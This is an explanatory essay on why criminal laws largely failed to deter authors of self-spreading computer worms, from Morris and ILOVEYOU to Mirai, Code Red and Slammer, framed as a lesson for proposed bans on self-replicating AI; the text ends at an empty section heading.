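# Why criminal prohibition failed to stop self-propagating malware, and what that implies for bans on replicating AI

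## Computer worms, the laws against them and how deterrence is supposed to work

A computer worm is malware (software written to harm, spy on or take over computers) that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Worms first became widely known in November 1988, when a graduate student at Cornell University released one onto the early Internet. The United States had already made such a release a crime, and the United Kingdom did so in 1990. Worms nevertheless caused outbreaks around the world from 1999 to 2017, and new ones still appear. A ban on replicating AI, meaning an AI system that can install and start a working copy of itself, or of an equivalent model, on another computer, would rely on much the same tool, a criminal statute backed by the threat of prosecution.

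### How a worm spreads

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) separate worms from viruses by how they travel. A worm crosses the network by itself, while a virus infects files that would otherwise stay where they are, so it needs some action by a user to spread and tends to spread more slowly. They concede that the line is not sharp, and later usage has blurred it further. Most people call Melissa (1999) and ILOVEYOU (2000) worms, although both arrived as email attachments that somebody had to open before each copy mailed itself to new victims.

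*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malware that spreads without the attacker having to break into each system separately. This matters for the law because arresting an attacker who controls malware by hand stops the attack, but a worm keeps copying itself after its author is arrested.

To spread, a worm first has to find a machine it can reach. The simplest method is scanning, which means trying network addresses in sequence or at random. Other worms take addresses from the machine they have just infected, for instance from an email address book. The worm then has to get into the new machine. Some worms carry an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. If the exploit targets a service that is always running, the worm needs no help from a user. A worm without an exploit can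 still trick a user into opening it. Finally, the worm's code has to start running on the new machine. Weaver and colleagues found that this step largely determines how fast a worm spreads. Some worms start almost at once, while others wait days or weeks for a user to log in or click.

The 1988 worm combined several of these methods. Its author, Robert Tappan Morris, gave it four ways to enter a computer, according to the Second Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It exploited a flaw in a mail program and another in a program that gave out information about a computer's users. It also used a feature that let a user of one machine enter another without a password, and it guessed passwords.

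Vendors fix flaws by releasing updates called patches, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. The patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation on most affected machines, can be long. Attackers can move quickly because, as Weaver and colleagues point out, most of a scanning worm's code does not depend on any particular flaw. An author can reuse that code with a new exploit, as the Slapper worm's author did with the source code of an older worm, Scalper. A new worm can therefore appear almost immediately after the flaw it uses is published.

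A worm's payload is whatever it does besides spreading. Many worms have no payload, or one that does not work, and do their harm by clogging machines and networks. Others build a botnet, a set of infected computers controlled by one operator, who may use them to send spam or flood a website with traffic. The infected machines usually fetch their instructions from a command server. Such a botnet has a weakness that a worm without an operator does not, because its operator must stay in contact with it through a server that defenders can seize.

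### What the law forbids

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Morris's appeal tested what it required. The 1986 wording punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that he had meant no damage, and the worm's design partly supports this. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy and normally moved on if it found one. Morris feared that administrators would set their machines to falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often each computer would be checked, and copies piled up until machines crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but network congestion delayed the message until it was too late.

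The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction. It read the word "intentionally" as applying to the access and not to the damage, so he was guilty even if he had not intended the damage. The trial court had sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The worm had cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

The present statute grades the offence by state of mind. The first part, in the official text on govinfo, covers a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization". The second covers intentional access that recklessly causes damage, and the third covers intentional access that causes damage and loss, whatever the intruder expected. According to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for the US Congress, intentional damage becomes a felony, with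 up to ten years in prison for a first offence, if it costs one victim $5,000 or affects ten computers within a year. Almost any working worm will meet the ten-computer threshold.

The American statute prohibits seven kinds of conduct, but merely writing malware is not one of them. Prosecutors instead charge developers with offenses such as conspiracy or aiding and abetting. Berris also describes a gap in the law on botnets. In one undercover investigation, the Justice Department found a man offering thousands of infected computers for sale but could not charge him, because it was unclear whether he had built the botnet or was only selling it.

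British law applies earlier, when the program is made. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, as later amended, a person commits an offence by making a program intending someone to use it to commit one of the Act's main offences. A security researcher who writes a worm for a closed laboratory network has no such intention, so the provision does not apply. The original Act required an intent to impair a computer or its data, and someone in Morris's position could have argued that he had none. Amendments that took effect in 2007 and 2008 extended the Act to recklessness and added the offence of making or supplying the tools.

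| Conduct | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware for criminal use | No separate offence; conspiracy or aiding and abetting may apply | Up to 2 years |
| Releasing a worm, damage intended | Up to 10 years for a first felony | Up to 10 years |
| Releasing a worm, reckless about damage | Up to 5 years for a first felony | Up to 10 years |
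| Releasing a worm, damage neither intended nor risked knowingly | Up to 1 year for a first offence, if loss follows | Up to 2 years, for the unauthorised access alone |
| Causing death, intentionally or recklessly | Up to life | Up to life |

Both statutes also apply across borders. The British one applies if the affected computer is in the United Kingdom, wherever the attacker is. An American court similarly ruled that the American one covered a defendant who had worked from Russia, because the computers he was accused of entering were in Connecticut. Treaties on cybercrime have spread comparable offences to many other countries. The American statute exempts the authorised work of intelligence agencies, but the law still leaves little room to release a damaging worm legally. If prohibition failed, the main reason must be how the threat of punishment affects the people it is aimed at.

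### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence is the prevention of an act by the threat of punishment. The theory goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and economists later gave it a simple form. A person weighs the gain from a crime against its expected cost:

expected cost = *p* × *S* × *d*

Here *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is its severity, and *d* is a discount for delay, a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller the later the punishment comes. In *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, Nagin stresses that *p* is itself the product of four probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that a caught offender is prosecuted, that a prosecuted offender is convicted, and that a convicted offender receives a penalty.

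Suppose, to use invented figures, that the police have a 10% chance of identifying a worm's author, that an identified author has a 50% chance of living where a court can reach him, and that 80% of trials end in prison. The probability of punishment, *p*, is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%, and a five-year sentence amounts to an expected punishment of 2.4 months. If the sentence begins three years after the crime and the author discounts the future by 20% a year, the expected punishment falls to about 1.2 months. In the formula, doubling either the sentence or the rate of identification would double the expected punishment. But if the author knows that no court can reach him, his expected punishment is zero, however long the sentence.

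People do not respond equally to the certainty and severity of punishment, although the formula treats them as interchangeable. Durlauf and Nagin ask which mix of the two a policymaker should choose for a given expected sentence, which is their product. Under California's "three strikes" law, offenders faced 25 years or more in prison for a third serious crime. Nagin reports that arrest rates were only about 20% lower among those with two strikes than in a comparable group with one. Much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and in Florida offending barely dropped at the age of 18, when young people move from juvenile to adult courts. By contrast, a randomised experiment that roughly doubled police patrols in high-crime places cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

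One plausible reason for the difference is that people can lose a job and the respect of family and friends through arrest alone, whatever the sentence. Another is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, as the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, notes. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. Speed's rank is less certain because, as Nagin points out, some people would rather get a prison term over with, and delay makes the punishment worse for them.

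The finding that certainty deters is well supported, but most of the support comes from a kind of policing that has no obvious counterpart on a network. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, by being visibly present where a crime might happen, and he found little evidence that better investigation after the event deters much. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less. A worm author is more like the fraudster than the robber, because no officer stands next to the vulnerable server, and if the police ever reach the author, it will be as investigators months later.

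### Conditions for deterring a worm author

The threat of punishment can work only if someone can identify the offender and a court can reach him. These two conditions determine *p*. Attribution, or establishing which person, group or state carried out an attack, is often hard. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017 and mark even the type of attacker as uncertain for nine of them. Morris released his worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin at Cornell. Offenders abroad can also be hard to bring to court, since the United States has no extradition treaty with some countries. Berris judges that prosecutions of foreign attackers may depend less on the scope of the statutes than on practical obstacles and foreign relations.

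The offender must also foresee the result and fear the penalty. Morris expected hardly anyone to notice his worm, so a penalty for crashing computers could not have weighed much with him, although the penalty for unauthorised access still could. Halstead and Righetti count criminal punishment among the reasons for private attackers to hold back, but for states they list diplomatic consequences and the risk that the worm will infect their own systems. Some private attackers do seem to fear punishment. The criminal group behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected around 10 million machines but never used them for a major attack, apparently because the botnet had attracted too much attention.

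Nobody knows how common such restraint is. Halstead and Righetti estimated a 4% chance that, within a year, at least one criminal group of about ten skilled hackers would be willing to launch a data-destroying worm if it could. The median estimate was 60% among the experts they surveyed and 90% among forecasters with strong records. Only four experts answered that round, so the figures mainly show how wide the disagreement is.

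For lone hobbyists, all three estimates were 90% or higher, mainly because there are so many hobbyists. A deterrence rate that would be a great success against burglary could still fail against worms. The same survey put the number of hobbyist hackers at roughly one million. If the law deterred 99.99% of them, 100 would remain, and a single capable one is enough for a global outbreak.

### What would count as failure

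To judge whether the prohibition failed, one would have to know how many worms people would have released without the law, and nobody can observe that number. Nagin describes the same difficulty for ordinary crime. A deterred crime leaves no record, and crime rates and penalties influence each other, so one cannot tell from a correlation between them which is the cause. The existence of worms therefore does not prove that the prohibition failed, just as the existence of burglary does not prove that laws against it are useless.

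Some indirect evidence is still available. The case for deterrence would be weaker if capable people kept releasing worms at the same rate after well-publicised convictions or heavier sentences, if worms declined after changes in software rather than after arrests, or if worm authors said they never thought about the law. The case would be stronger if groups held back a working worm for fear of the police, or if attackers took care to limit its spread. A fall in worms soon after a run of arrests, with no technical change to explain it, would be even stronger evidence that deterrence works.

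Even a law that deters nobody may be worth having. It allows incapacitation, since an author in prison cannot easily release a second worm, though the first may still be spreading. It can also establish a norm, so that students and employers know that releasing a worm is wrong and not a prank, and disapproval may restrain people who never think about prison. The law also authorizes action against property as well as people. The American statute lets victims sue for damages and court orders, and lets the government confiscate property used in the crime. Those powers can be useful when the author is unknown or out of reach, because a court can order the seizure of a command server without first putting its operator on trial.

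## Prosecuting worm authors, from Melissa and ILOVEYOU to Mirai

Police have caught some worm authors within days of an outbreak. Melissa, an early example, was an email worm that appeared on 26 March 1999. It travelled inside Word documents and mailed itself to the first 50 addresses in each victim's Outlook address book. Police arrested its author, David Smith, a New Jersey programmer, on 1 April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). Lemos (1999) reported in *Melissa conviction to stop virus writers?* that when Smith pleaded guilty that December, the federal prosecutor hoped for a "significant deterrent impact". The prosecutor thought that people inclined to white-collar crime weigh the risk against the reward.

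Less than five months later, a student in Manila released ILOVEYOU, which spread about 15 times faster than Melissa. Investigators identified him within days, but no court convicted him.

### How ILOVEYOU worked

The worm arrived as an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Windows normally hid the ".vbs", which marked the file as a program, so it looked like a text file. When a recipient opened it, the worm mailed a copy of itself to everyone in the Outlook address book, overwrote files on the hard disk and tried to steal passwords. The next victims were more likely to open the attachment because it came from someone they knew.

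CNN (2020) reconstructed the ILOVEYOU outbreak from interviews and official reports. The first calls for help came in Hong Kong on the afternoon of 4 May 2000, and the worm spread west as offices opened. Within five hours it had infected more than a million computers across Asia, Europe and North America. The House of Commons, Ford and Microsoft took email servers offline. A copy reached a US Army mailing list with 50,000 subscribers, and almost every major American base lost email for hours. An official American warning went out too late to help much.

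Rough estimates of the damage run from $5.5 billion to $10 billion. The worm was a plain script, so every victim received its source code. This let antivirus companies write a remedy quickly, but it also let imitators release new versions within hours, with subject lines such as "Mother's Day" and "VIRUS ALERT!!!".

### The search for the author

The author had done little to hide. His code contained two email addresses at a Philippine provider and the name of GRAMMERSoft, a group at AMA Computer College in Manila that helped students cheat on homework. The worm sent stolen passwords to a server at Sky Internet, a Manila company that soon took the server offline. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* recounts that internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in a Manila apartment.

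Finding a legal basis for a search took longer. *Philippines, like most other countries, lacks resources to fight cybercrime* (Teves, 2000) describes agents waiting for days while prosecutors looked for a law that might apply and then tried to persuade judges to issue a warrant. A judge signed one on 8 May. The agents arrested a bank employee, Reonel Ramones, and released him the next day for lack of evidence. They seized 17 diskettes but found no computer or modem.

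Ramones shared the apartment with his girlfriend and her brother, Onel de Guzman, who was out when the agents came. De Guzman said many years later that his mother had hidden his equipment, but according to Computer Weekly she missed the diskettes, which held the names of classmates. Prosecutors may therefore have lost their best evidence during the days they spent looking for a statute.

More evidence came from de Guzman's college, where he had proposed a thesis on a program to steal Windows passwords so that people who could not afford internet access could use other people's accounts. His teacher rejected it and wrote "this is illegal" in the margin. At a press conference on 11 May, de Guzman said he might have released the worm by accident.

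### Why the Philippines could not convict him

The teacher was wrong about the law, because the Philippines had no statute against computer crime. Investigators instead tried a law on credit card fraud, the *Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998*. The Act defines an "access device" as a card, code, account number or other means of account access that someone can use to obtain money, goods or services, and it punishes the use of a stolen device with intent to defraud. A stolen internet password arguably fits that definition.

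The chief state counsel, Elmer Bautista, rejected this reading. In a memorandum quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*, he noted that the Act does not mention hacking and said that a hacker intends to destroy files, not to defraud. His second reason fits de Guzman poorly, since the thesis proposed using a paid service without paying for it. But a prosecutor would also have had to prove that de Guzman used the stolen passwords, and CNN reports that he apparently never managed to retrieve them, or at least never used them.

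The investigators asked for charges anyway, adding theft. On 21 August 2000 the Philippine justice department dismissed the case, ruling that the card law did not cover hacking and that the evidence of theft was too thin. The investigators asked it to reconsider, according to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*, and were still pursuing de Guzman a year after the outbreak, but they never succeeded.

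By then the Philippines had a law against hacking. A bill on electronic commerce had sat in Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it, according to Cutler's *Philippines / Cyber Law* (2000). Congress passed it within weeks of the outbreak, and the president approved it on 14 June. The *Electronic Commerce Act* punishes hacking, including the introduction of viruses, with six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos. It could not apply to de Guzman because the Philippine constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish acts that were legal at the time. Sosa's *Country Report on Cybercrime*, a paper by a senior Philippine police officer, cites the same principle through the Latin maxim that there is no crime without a law. The first conviction under the new hacking provision came in September 2005, for break-ins at government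 websites, and the offender received probation.

The gap in Philippine law also blocked a trial in the United States. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. The U.S. Senate's *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines* (1995) requires an offence that both countries punish with more than a year in prison. The treaty does not let a country refuse extradition because the suspect is its own citizen or because it has dropped its own charges, so the missing statute was the decisive problem. The American government could still have asked the Philippines to hand over de Guzman as a favour, but it had no right to insist.

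In the deterrence formula, *p* was zero. Many other countries had the same legal gap. A Norwegian judge who kept a list counted only 37 countries with laws against unauthorised access in May 2000. But the gap alone does not explain the outbreak, because de Guzman went ahead even though his teacher had told him that his project was illegal.

In 2020 he finally admitted to the journalist Geoff White that he had written the worm. The BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* gives his account. He had first sent an earlier version only to people in the Philippines, because he wanted passwords that worked locally. In spring 2000 he added code that mailed copies to a victim's contacts, and he chose a title that would appeal to people anywhere. He sent the worm to someone in Singapore and went out drinking with a friend. "I didn't expect it would get to the US and Europe,"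 he said. When White interviewed him, he regretted the worm and was running a small phone repair stall.

### The authors who were caught

Other authors lived in countries that had the necessary laws. The table gives the best-known convictions after Morris's.

| Author | Worm | How investigators identified him | Release to arrest | Main charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Smith, US | Melissa, 1999 | Tip from America Online; he had posted the worm from a stolen AOL account | 6 days | Spreading a virus with intent to cause damage | 20 months in prison |
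| Jan de Wit, Netherlands | Anna Kournikova, 2001 | He confessed online and went to the police | 3 days | Spreading data intended to cause damage | 150 hours of community service |
| Simon Vallor, UK | Gokar, Redesi and Admirer, 2001 | The FBI traced him with help from Smith | 2 to 4 months | Unauthorised modification of computers | 2 years in prison |
| Jeffrey Parson, US | Blaster variant, 2003 | The worm contained his nickname and contacted his website | About 2 weeks | Intentionally damaging computers | 18 months in prison |
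| Sven Jaschan, Germany | Netsky and Sasser, 2004 | Acquaintances informed Microsoft in the hope of a reward | 1 week after Sasser | Computer sabotage and altering data | 21 months, suspended |
| Farid Essebar, Morocco | Zotob, 2005 | His nickname and a server address were in the code | 12 days | Illegal access to computers and related offences | 2 years in prison at trial |
| Li Jun, China | Panda, 2006 | The code carried a signature pointing to Wuhan, his home city | About 3 months | Sabotaging computer systems | 4 years in prison |
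| Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, US | Mirai, 2016 | The FBI and a journalist linked online nicknames to real people | Guilty pleas after about 16 months | Conspiracy to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 5 years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service each |

Most of these men gave themselves away. Parson, who was 18, took the existing Blaster worm, renamed its main file after his own nickname, "teekid", and made infected computers contact a website registered in his name. Essebar signed himself "Diabl0". De Wit posted an admission and then turned himself in to the police. Mirai's creators were more careful, and investigators needed more than a year to obtain their guilty pleas.

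The sentences bore little relation to the harm the worms caused. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos thought Vallor's two-year sentence was perhaps the toughest any virus writer had received. Yet he also judged that de Wit's worm had spread much faster and further than Vallor's three combined (Computer Crime Research Center, 2003). De Wit received community service, and an appeal court upheld the sentence.

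The federal guidelines called for 46 to 57 months in prison for Smith, but the judge gave him far less because he had helped in other investigations after his arrest. Court papers made public in 2003 show that Smith, working under a false identity, gave the FBI de Wit's name and address and helped it find Vallor. His conviction therefore made it easier to catch other malware authors, an effect that a simple calculation of one offender's risk leaves out.

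### Microsoft's rewards

In November 2003 Microsoft set up a $5 million fund to pay for information about people who released malware. It offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the people who wrote two worms from that summer, Blaster and Sobig, and in January 2004 it made a similar offer for a variant of Mydoom. Microsoft wanted to raise the chance of identifying worm authors by giving their friends a reason to talk.

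Informants led police to Jaschan, who wrote the Sasser worm. Sasser began spreading at the end of April 2004. On 5 May, people who knew him asked Microsoft's German office whether they could expect a reward. Microsoft had not announced one for Sasser, but it agreed to pay $250,000 if their information led to a conviction. Its engineers compared the information with the worm's code, and the company brought in the FBI and the German police. Officers arrested Jaschan on 7 May at his family's home in the village of Waffensen. He admitted writing both Sasser and Netsky, an email worm that had been spreading since February. A German court convicted him in July 2005, and Microsoft then paid two informants.

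No other payment for a worm author is publicly known. The offers for the original Blaster, Sobig, Mydoom and, later, Conficker produced no convictions. Rewards suit cases like Jaschan's, where a teenager has told acquaintances what he did and lives in a country whose police will act on a tip. They work less well against criminal groups, because the members share the profits and could incriminate themselves by talking. Since Microsoft paid only on conviction, an informant in a country that would not prosecute had little to gain.

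### Mirai's source code

The Mirai case shows that a worm can outlast the conviction of its authors. Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device scanned the Internet for others and tried to log in to them with about 60 factory-set combinations of user name and password. When one worked, the device reported it to a server, which installed Mirai on the newly found one. The botnet grew to hundreds of thousands of devices. Mirai's authors used it to flood websites with traffic and also rented it to others. In September 2016 they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline.

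On 30 September Jha published Mirai's source code on a hacker forum under the name Anna-senpai. He admitted in his plea agreement that he wanted to be able to explain the code away if police found it on his computer. Possession would prove little if anyone could download it. Fear of prosecution therefore led him to make a working worm available to anyone.

Other people used Mirai's code almost at once. On 21 October a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach. In November the British hacker Daniel Kaye cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers while trying to infect their routers with a variant of Mirai. A German court gave Kaye a suspended sentence, and an English court later sent him to prison for 32 months for attacks on a Liberian telephone company. Kenneth Schuchman, an American who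 helped build the Satori botnet from Mirai's code, was sentenced to 13 months in prison in 2020.

By then Jha, White and Norman were working for the FBI, which kept them out of prison. The prosecution stopped the three men but had no effect on the code. In 2025 Aisuru, another botnet descended from Mirai, produced some of the largest traffic floods ever recorded.

Mirai is an extreme case of an older pattern, in which worm authors reuse other people's code. According to Securelist's *The Melissa virus struck 6 years ago today*, other authors used Melissa's code to create dozens of email worms. De Wit wrote hardly any code himself and made his worm within a few hours, using a kit that an Argentine programmer had put online.

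### How likely was punishment?

These cases allow a rough estimate of *p*, the probability that the author of a major worm ends up with a conviction. No official list of major worms exists, so the estimate starts from 20 well-known ones, leaving out those for which governments have blamed other states:

- **Author convicted (7):** Melissa, Anna Kournikova, Netsky, Sasser, Zotob, Panda and Mirai.
- **Author identified but not convicted (1):** ILOVEYOU.
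- **No author convicted (12):** Code Red, Sircam, Nimda, Klez, Slammer, Blaster, Welchia, Sobig, Mydoom, Bagle, Storm and Conficker.

Parson does not count here because he only altered Blaster, and nobody has been convicted of writing the original. Seven out of 20 is 35%, but with so few cases, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 18% to 57%.

The figure also depends on which worms are counted. People may remember Anna Kournikova, Zotob and Panda partly because their authors went to court. Without those three, the figure falls to 4 out of 17, or 24%. Adding the worms that governments attribute to states would also lower it, since the officers charged over them remain in their home countries.

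Severity is easier to measure. Of the ten people in the table, five went to prison, for terms of between 18 months and four years. The other five served no prison time for their worms. The average over all ten is 13.4 months. Courts passed sentence nearly a year and a half after the worm's release on average, so with a discount of 20% a year, *d* is about 0.73. The expected punishment is then:

0.35 × 13.4 × 0.73 ≈ 3.4 months in prison

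With the lower estimate of *p*, 24%, it is about 2.3 months.

That is a mild penalty for an act that can cost strangers billions of dollars. Still, the chance of punishment is higher than for burglary. American police solve only about one burglary in seven, and not all of those cases end in a conviction. If only the average chance of punishment mattered, worm authors would have had more reason to hold back than burglars.

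But the average combines authors who faced very different risks. Those who signed their code, told their friends or used their own websites had a high chance of arrest. The chance was probably far lower for those who did none of this, and no court has convicted anyone of writing Slammer, Sobig or Conficker. An author who knows how to stay anonymous can therefore discount the threat of prosecution, and those most exposed to it often gave it little thought.

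### Young, careless and surprised

Apart from Smith, who was 30, the men in the table were between 17 and 25 when they released their worms. Sarah Gordon, a researcher who spent much of the 1990s interviewing virus writers, had found reasons to doubt that the law would restrain people of that age. *Virus Writers* (Gordon, 2000) summarizes surveys and interviews with four groups. The teenagers had average or above-average intelligence and normal moral development. They knew that damaging other people's data was wrong, but they accepted no responsibility when their own viruses spread. Students agreed that illegal acts were wrong but were mostly unconcerned about the results of their own. Former virus writers had typically stopped because they were bored or short of time.

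Only the adults who still wrote viruses, the smallest group, scored below the norm for moral development. Gordon inferred that fear of punishment would influence them more than respect for the law, so their behaviour would depend on how likely they thought prosecution was. She cited research suggesting that parents and friends influence young people more than the police do. The interviews date from 1994 and were with people willing to talk, so the findings may not apply well to professional criminals.

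De Guzman's story fits her description of the students. Like Morris before him, he misjudged how far the worm would spread, expecting a few more passwords rather than a global outbreak. He knew he was taking passwords, but according to Schneier's *Interview with the Author of the 2000 Love Bug Virus*, he argued that the owners lost nothing by sharing them.

Youth also reduced the punishment. Jaschan was 17 when he wrote Sasser, so the court treated him as a juvenile, which helps explain the suspended sentence.

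Notoriety could also bring praise and job offers. A Philippine columnist called de Guzman a genius who had put the country on the map, and he received several job offers, at least one of them from Silicon Valley. In Taiwan, prosecutors at first could not charge Chen Ing-hau, who had written the destructive CIH virus, because the law required a victim to complain. Gordon notes that about 20 technology firms competed to hire him. The German security firm Securepoint hired Jaschan before his trial. For a young programmer with few prospects, such offers raised the possible gain from writing a worm, while the expected penalty stayed at a few months.

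### Did the arrests discourage others?

The judge who sentenced Smith said that prison was necessary to deter others, according to The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*. The order of events gives little support to the idea that punishment deterred others. ILOVEYOU followed Smith's guilty plea, and de Wit released his worm nine months after a police raid on an apartment in Manila made front pages worldwide. Parson released his seven months after Vallor went to prison, and Jaschan released his less than six months after Parson's arrest.

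These men, however, are only the ones whom the threat of prosecution failed to stop. Halstead and Righetti find that individual hackers regularly launched major worms from 1998 to 2005, and that states carried out the recent major attacks. The change came soon after Jaschan and Essebar were each caught within two weeks of an outbreak, which would have alarmed hobbyists. Smith's work for the FBI gave virus writers another reason to worry, since any online acquaintance might be an informer.

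The timing fits other explanations equally well. Halstead and Righetti themselves credit better security, which made a major worm much harder to write. Criminals were also learning to make money from botnets, which earn more when nobody notices them. The former virus writers Gordon described had gradually stopped without police intervention.

As a direct test, Gordon gave virus writers a questionnaire before Smith's sentencing and planned to repeat it afterwards, while tracking the number of new viruses in circulation and of websites that offered them. Delays to the sentencing held up the second round. Ford's doctoral thesis summarises the research and reports its conclusion that laws have a limited effect on virus writing. The laws may still have deterred some people, most plausibly adults in countries where the police were making arrests.

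## Code Red and Slammer: patched flaws and unknown authors

Code Red and Slammer, whose authors remain unknown, spread without any help from users. Microsoft had released patches for the flaws they exploited, a month before Code Red's outbreak in 2001 and six months before Slammer's in 2003. Installing those patches would have protected machines from both worms, even though the law had not stopped their authors.

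### Code Red

Both worms exploited a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft it so that the computer runs it as instructions. On 18 June 2001, the security company eEye published the flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that Code Red used. Microsoft (2001) issued a bulletin the same day, urging administrators to install the patch immediately.

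The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and did little harm because its author had mistakenly made the random number generator always start from the same value, so every copy attacked the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July someone, perhaps not the original author, released a corrected version. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that this version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

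Code Red's author programmed it to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month and to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th. The spread on 19 July stopped at midnight UTC only because of this schedule. A few machines with wrong clocks kept scanning, and on 1 August the worm began to spread again, reaching about 275,000 machines within a day.

The White House avoided the flood by changing its website's address. The worm's author had targeted the site's numerical address rather than its name, and infected machines first checked that a web server was answering there. eEye's staff had analysed the code within days of the first infections, so the target was public before the attack began. According to GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001), the site moved to the neighbouring address, which ended in 92 instead of 91. Browsers looked up the name and found the new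 address, while the worm kept targeting the old one. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, called the attack "trivially easy" to disable and warned that future attackers would not make the same mistake.

### Slammer

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and a smaller version of it, MSDE, which ran on many desktop computers. Microsoft released a patch on 24 July 2002, a week after a British security company reported the flaw. The worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the Internet, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

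Slammer spread so fast because it did not have to wait for replies. A machine infected with Code Red had to open a connection to each address before it could send the worm, and it spent most of its time waiting for addresses that never answered, so it managed about 11 attempts a second. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which the vulnerable program accepted without a connection. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its bandwidth allowed, on average about 4,000 a second.

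Slammer had no payload, but its traffic overloaded networks around the world. Panko (2003), in *Slammer*, reports that most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines became unavailable, and that emergency dispatchers outside Seattle had to work on paper. Most South Korean broadband customers lost their connections.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Buffer overflow in the IIS web server | Buffer overflow in SQL Server 2000 and MSDE |
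| Patch | 18 June 2001 | 24 July 2002 |
| Main outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Time from patch to outbreak | 31 days | 185 days |
| Speed | Most vulnerable machines within 14 hours | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes |
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| What stopped the spread | The worm's own timer | A shortage of uninfected victims |

### Counting infections with network telescopes

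Most of these figures come from researchers at CAIDA, the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis in San Diego, and their colleagues elsewhere. They used network telescopes, which are large blocks of Internet addresses that few or no computers use. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so most traffic that arrives there comes from scanning or from the side effects of attacks. A worm that picks addresses at random hits a telescope in proportion to its size, so researchers can estimate the worm's activity on the whole Internet from the part they see.

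For Code Red, the main telescope covered 1/256 of all addresses, so a machine that sent 11 probes a second would hit it about every 23 seconds. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two connection requests to computers that did not exist. This method works only over short periods, because many internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, and the same machine can then be counted more than once. In the first half of August, two million addresses sent out Code Red, but Moore and colleagues never saw more than about 143,000 active in any ten-minute period.

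Slammer was harder to measure because the researchers could watch only about 1/16,000 of the address space, and errors in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever trying those addresses. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and were sure the true number was higher.

### Who installed the patches

CAIDA also measured how quickly people patched their machines after Code Red. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, its researchers picked 10,000 of the addresses infected on 19 July and tested whether the machines there still had the flaw. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day, even though the news media widely reported that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. By mid-August, owners had patched about 60% of the infected machines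 in the United States but only 13% of those in China.

Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies leave their web servers on overnight, so this pattern points to office computers. Moore and colleagues suspected that the users of these computers were running web server software without knowing it. They questioned the practice of switching such software on automatically, a default Microsoft later changed. They concluded that patching individual machines would not be enough to control worms.

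Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch, but Panko describes why many did not. The July patch required administrators to make many changes by hand, and a second patch in October could undo the first unless they chose a particular option. An easier update came out only eight days before the outbreak. Administrators had also seen Microsoft's patches crash working systems, so they hesitated to install new ones on important databases.

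MSDE was a further problem because other companies had built it into their products, and many owners did not know they were running it. The Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, yet unpatched desktop computers still clogged its network. Slammer also hit Microsoft hard. Panko nevertheless blames administrators too, since some had managed to update all their servers within three days of the patch's release. Delays in patching remained common long afterwards, and in 2017 WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

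### A model of the spread

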